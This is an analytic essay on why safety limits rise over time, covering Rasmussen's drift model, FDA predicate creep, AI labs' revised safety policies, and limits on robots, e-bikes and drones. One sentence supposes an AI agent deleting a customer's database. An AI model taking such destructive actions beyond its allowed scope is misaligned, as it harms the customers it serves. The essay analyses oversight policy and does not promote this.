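Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had added equipment, taken too many passengers, accepted overloaded trucks and put the crew under time pressure. Each was trying to run one part of the business efficiently, and none could see how the decisions combined. Backup protections make the danger harder to see, because removing one of three has no visible effect. Rasmussen therefore expected layered protections to decay wherever cost pressure dominates.

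Rasmussen's model explains how people weaken a limit in daily use better than it explains why a company officially raises one. It fits coding agents well, since many users who tired of approval requests wrote rules that allowed almost anything. The model is a poor fit for Bing Chat, because Microsoft raised the turn limit deliberately and announced most of the increases. Boeing's leaders also made a deliberate decision when they approved wider authority for MCAS in a single day, although the missing safety analysis looks more like the drift Rasmussen described.

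Rasmussen doubted that a wider margin would help for long, because people adapt to it and use it up. Safety campaigns work only while someone keeps running them. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practice working near it, which he thought might be safer than a very large margin that decays unpredictably. This is a good argument against setting a limit far lower than the harm requires, but it depends on knowing where the boundary is. An installer can find out how hard a robot hits, whereas nobody yet knows what harm becomes possible at a given pretraining loss.

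### Spending the margin

In *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, Woods (2002) states a "law of stretched systems", which he traces to Rasmussen and Hirschhorn. The law is that "every system is stretched to operate at its capacity". When something improves, people use the improvement to work faster or take on more. Woods quotes a review of military equipment from the Gulf War. Designers meant the equipment to reduce fatigue, but commanders used it to demand more of the crews.

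By the contact formula for robots, *F* = *v*√(*μk*), a padded cover that halves the stiffness *k* reduces the peak force by 29 percent at the same speed. The installer can instead run the arm 41 percent faster with the same peak force as before, and Woods's law predicts that installers will do this.

Using the margin this way doesn't necessarily erode safety. The worker is no worse off, and the factory produces more. But the safety argument now depends on the cover, which can tear or come loose. The argument also fails if somebody later cites the same cover to justify a second increase.

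Cobots support Woods's law, because better sensing allowed installers to run arms faster around people. Coding agents support it too, because they could work longer between interruptions once an automatic reviewer replaced most approval requests. MCAS doesn't fit, because Boeing widened its authority without adding any protection that could have made up for the change. Mercedes-Benz doesn't fit either, because it never used most of the speed increase that UN Regulation 157 allowed. Woods's phrase "every system" is therefore too strong. Woods also gives no rate at which margins disappear, so a limit that has lasted ten years could be an exception to the law or a slow example of it.

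### Each version compared with the last

Small increases can add up if reviewers compare each version only with the one before. Seven increases of 10 percent nearly double a limit (1.1⁷ = 1.95). Microsoft raised Bing Chat's session limit sixfold in steps of at most 50 percent.

US regulation of medical devices is the best-documented example of approval by comparison. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. The manufacturer rarely has to provide clinical evidence. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, and the chain of comparisons can go back to products sold before 1976, when US law did not yet require proof of safety and effectiveness.

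Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, studied the 77 surgical meshes, used to support weakened tissue, that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. For the 74 with usable records, they traced these chains of predicates as far back as the records allowed. A typical mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. They traced 70 percent of the meshes to products from before 1976, and the other chains ended in missing records. Eleven ancestors had more than 100 descendants each, and the public files contained no clinical data for any of these eleven.

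A chain like this can pass on a flaw that nobody has noticed. Manufacturers had recalled three of the ancestral meshes because of faults in design or materials that seriously harmed patients, and 12 of the 74 new meshes (16 percent) descended from at least one of the three. But Zargar and Carr didn't test whether those 12 had inherited the faults.

The comparison can also go wrong when a device combines features from several predicates. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) describes a metal hip implant with three features, each taken from a device that regulators already considered safe. Nobody tested the combination on patients before the implant went on sale, and the manufacturer had to recall it because it shed particles. Similarly, an AI agent's permissions can be unsafe together even if each was considered safe on its own.

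Lefkovich and Rothenberg studied the da Vinci Si surgical robot, which the FDA cleared in 2009. They found 50 devices in its network, in 15 product categories that included freezing instruments and a surgical sponge. None of the simpler devices resembled a complete surgical robot. They call this gradual change "predicate creep", but they don't claim that it made the robot unsafe. They argue that some creep is necessary, because a rule that allowed only identical devices would end innovation. They propose using changes of product category to find the large jumps, and requiring more evidence for those jumps, such as a small clinical trial.

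Recall statistics don't establish whether approving devices by comparison with earlier ones is dangerous. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reports that devices based on recalled predicates are more likely to be recalled themselves. But *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that devices with full premarket approval, which involves clinical trials, had 2.7 times the recall risk of 510(k) devices. The FDA reserves full approval mainly for the riskiest devices, so the difference is weak evidence of which process works better.

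The chains may be getting faster. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers all 168 such devices from 2024, of which 94.6 percent came through 510(k). Their predicates had been on the market for a median of 2.2 years, compared with an average of 4.5 years for the meshes. At those rates, seven generations take about 15 years instead of 31. Over a third of the predicates didn't use machine learning. Manufacturers have a good reason to argue that a product is nothing new, because the median review took 151 days under 510(k) and 372 days under the route for new types of device.

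Boeing's engineers had a similar incentive to treat MCAS as familiar. AI companies' safety rules can change in the same way. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists these steps, among others:

- In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval for comprehensive testing from three months to six, and replaced a specific safety buffer with a general requirement.
- In March 2025, it dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next safety level in advance.
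- In May 2025, the month it activated the ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop.
- In February 2026, it rewrote the whole policy.

Anthropic gave reasons for these changes, some of them convincing. For example, it found that testing every three months left teams too little time to improve the tests. Other revisions made the policy stricter, such as one in April 2026 that let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust approve its outside reviewers. But a reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one could easily miss how far the policy has moved since 2023. Reviewers can avoid this by also comparing each new version with the last one that had a full assessment.

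### When a rival has weaker safeguards

A company that keeps a limit alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, covers the case in which another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only if:

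- it judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. The argument for it is that strict safeguards prevent little harm overall if attackers can switch to a less protected model. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of misuse attempts, and those on a rival's equally capable model stop 60 percent. Attackers who can choose will use the rival's model.

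This reasoning is much weaker for accidents. If an OpenAI agent deletes a customer's database, the damage is the same however careless the rival's agents are, and looser safeguards add to the total damage. OpenAI also decides for itself whether an increase in risk is meaningful. The clause applies to models capable enough to do harm, for which safeguards matter most.

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards when it came under pressure in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes tighter security in OpenAI's research environments and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. The article also reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the 2025 clause may not survive in its original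 form. The overhead creates the kind of cost pressure that Rasmussen described, because OpenAI could do more work on the same computers without the monitoring.

Anthropic has changed its policy because of competition too. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping risk acceptable whatever other developers did. The policy that replaced it in February (Anthropic, 2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause, and quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic didn't lower any of its protections.

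The July 2026 version still commits Anthropic to delaying "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress, in two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to delaying if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when competitive pressure is greatest.

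Competition explains these policies well because the companies cite it as a reason. It explains less about UN Regulation 157, which held all carmakers to the same speed limit, so none could gain an advantage by ignoring it. Competition with Airbus influenced the design of the 737 MAX, but Boeing gave MCAS wider authority because of a handling problem in test flights.

### The case for starting low and raising the limit

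There is a strong case that a rising limit is often a success, although all of these explanations make it sound like a failure. The people who set the first limit know less about the system than those who set later ones, so they sensibly choose a cautious number. Experience then shows which dangers were real. If the limit never moved, it would keep restricting everyone to guard against dangers that turned out not to be real.

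OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* applies this argument to AI. The company once expected a sudden jump to human-level AI, so it treated early models with great caution and initially withheld GPT‑2. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety" because the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It argues that releasing models in steps, which it calls iterative deployment, reveals kinds of misuse that no laboratory would have thought of, gives society time to adapt, and lets people benefit from AI in the meantime.

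Past cases give some support for raising limits in small steps. It would have been a mistake to keep OpenAI's length caps for GPT-3 or the 2006 force cap on cobots forever, and OpenAI learned this about its own caps by trying longer outputs. Small steps also keep mistakes small if the possible damage grows gradually, because a system slightly stronger than a safe one should be only slightly dangerous.

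But the argument works only if problems show up while they are still small. MCAS was far more dangerous at 2.5 degrees than at 0.6, because a pilot could no longer reliably overcome it with the control column. Safe flights at 0.6 degrees would not have revealed that. OpenAI accepts part of this objection, calling lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive. It also says some future models may be too risky to release widely, and that it might then restrict them to trusted users or release only what the AI has produced.

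Operators also need more experience when the stakes are higher. After *n* tasks without a failure, an operator can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. An operator that can accept one serious failure in 1,000 tasks therefore needs about 3,000 tasks without one. If a new permission doubles the damage from each failure, the acceptable rate halves and the operator needs about 6,000. After five doublings, it needs about 96,000. The tasks must be done under the new permission, so the operator should first grant it to a small group or in a setting where mistakes are easy to undo.

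Iterative deployment is a strong argument for steps that can be reversed but a weak one for steps that can't. Microsoft could have cut Bing Chat's turn limit again within a day, but nobody can take back a model once its weights are on thousands of computers.

### What evidence would justify a step

Before raising a limit, whoever is responsible for it should have:

1. A record of the harm that the old limit was meant to prevent.
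2. Tests at the new limit, with the tools, attachments and users the system will have in practice.
3. A measured failure rate for any protection that replaces the old limit, including how often it fails when people are trying to defeat it.
4. A comparison with the last version that had a full safety assessment, so that small changes can't accumulate unnoticed.
5. A stated result that would lead them to lower the limit again, and someone with the power to do it.

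The amount of evidence needed depends on the possible harm. A chatbot that might become confused in a long conversation needs a few thousand test conversations and a way to reset it. An agent that could destroy a hospital's records needs tested backups and limits on deletion before it gets write access. AI models also need retesting as people find ways to get more capability from them.

A useful tool from medical regulation is the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer specifies future software updates and asks the FDA to authorize them. The manufacturer therefore commits itself before it has a finished update to sell. Almarie and colleagues found such plans for only 28 of the 168 devices from 2024, though the FDA's guidance was new that year.

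### Robots, electric bicycles and drones

Some limits last, such as the speed limit for industrial robots while technicians teach them new movements. The technicians often stand within reach of the arm, holding a control that stops it when they let go. The international robot standard limits the arm to 250 millimeters per second in this mode, and ISO kept the figure in 2025. At that speed, the arm moves 12.5 centimeters in the half second that someone might need to react. At 2 meters per second, it would move 1 meter.

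Robot makers lose very little by keeping this limit. It applies while the robot is being taught, when it isn't producing anything, so a faster teaching speed would not shorten the production cycle. Earlier editions of the standard also allowed an optional faster manual mode, with extra conditions, so technicians who had to check a program at higher speed could do so without raising the limit for everyone.

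The European Union's limit for electric bicycles has lasted since 2002. An electric bicycle counts as an ordinary bicycle if its motor has a continuous rated power of at most 250 watts, helps only while the rider pedals, and cuts out at 25 km/h. Faster models with assistance up to 45 km/h are legal, but they need type approval, and countries generally require insurance and a license plate. At 45 km/h, a bicycle and rider have 3.2 times the kinetic energy they have at 25 km/h.

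Manufacturers would probably sell faster bicycles if they could, and some riders fit illegal kits that raise the cutoff. Supporters of a higher limit can point to the US, where many states allow assistance up to 20 miles per hour (32 km/h). But European manufacturers also benefit from the rule, because it keeps their products free of registration and insurance. Some of the pressure has shifted from speed to power. The 250-watt limit applies to continuous output, and in 2025 Bosch raised the peak output of one of its popular motors to 750 watts. Germany's bicycle industry association, ZIV, proposed a 750-watt cap on peak power that year because it feared that increasingly powerful motors would cause electric bicycles to lose their legal status.

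DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, used software to stop its drones from flying in restricted areas, such as those around major airports, unless the pilot obtained an unlock. US aviation law had never required these blocks, and in January 2025 DJI replaced them in the US with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. It argued that pilots are responsible for where they fly, and pointed to newer rules under which drones broadcast their identity and location. Flying near an airport without permission remained illegal.

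Broadcasting a drone's location helps police find the pilot, but it doesn't keep the drone away from an airliner. The change was therefore justified only if warnings and the fear of being caught keep drones away about as well as the software did. DJI had made a similar change in several European countries a year earlier, so researchers could check whether drone sightings near airports rose more there afterward than in countries where DJI kept the blocks.

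The table compares these limits with two that rose.

| Limit | Legal force | Ease of measurement | Cost to the seller | Who may change it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot teaching speed, 250 mm/s | Indirect; buyers and regulators expect makers to follow the standard | Easy | Very low | ISO's member bodies | Held |
| EU electric bicycles, 25 km/h | Law | Easy | Some lost sales, but also freedom from registration | EU lawmakers | Held, under pressure |
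| DJI's US flight blocks | None | Easy | Frustrated customers and unlock requests | DJI alone | Removed |
| UN automated lane keeping, 60 km/h | Law in countries that apply the regulation | Easy | High; the system was useful only in slow traffic | Governments together | Raised to 130 km/h |
| Bing Chat, 5 turns per session | None | Easy | High; users wanted longer chats | Microsoft alone | Raised to 30 |

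Ease of measurement can't explain why some limits rose and others held, because anyone with the right equipment could check all five. Legal force helps a limit hold, but governments still raised the limit on automated lane keeping within two years. Who may change a limit seems to affect how carefully it changes more than whether it changes. Governments added new requirements for automated driving before the higher speed applied, whereas DJI and Microsoft could change their limits with a software update.

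A limit's cost to the seller best fits the pattern of which limits rise and which hold. The robot limit costs sellers almost nothing, and the bicycle limit gives them a benefit they would lose if it were removed. The 2025 robot standard similarly benefits makers of very weak robots by letting them use simpler safety electronics. Attaching a benefit to a limit may preserve it more reliably than asking companies to bear its cost indefinitely.

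### Limits that nobody writes about

Five limits are too few to separate four possible causes, and they are not a random sample. Most of the robot, car, aircraft and AI cases attracted attention because a limit rose, an accident happened or a company changed its mind, while a robot cell that has run at the same speed since 2012 doesn't get reported.

This can badly distort how often limits seem to rise. If 100 out of 1,000 limits rise, and writers describe half of those but only 1 percent of the limits that stay the same, readers will hear about 50 that rose and 9 that didn't. They would conclude that about 85 percent of limits rise, when the true share is 10 percent. Rasmussen's theory has the same weakness. He drew on Zeebrugge, Chernobyl and other disasters, which can show how organizations drifted toward an accident but not how many drifted the same way and then corrected themselves.

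A fair estimate would start with a complete list of limits at some past date. Researchers could take every numerical limit in the 2006 robot standard, or every capability threshold that AI companies had published by January 2025, and record which ones later rose, fell, stayed the same or disappeared. They would also need to record whether new evidence came before each change. Zargar and Carr came closer to this than most by including every mesh cleared over three years, but they had no record of the devices that manufacturers abandoned or the FDA rejected.
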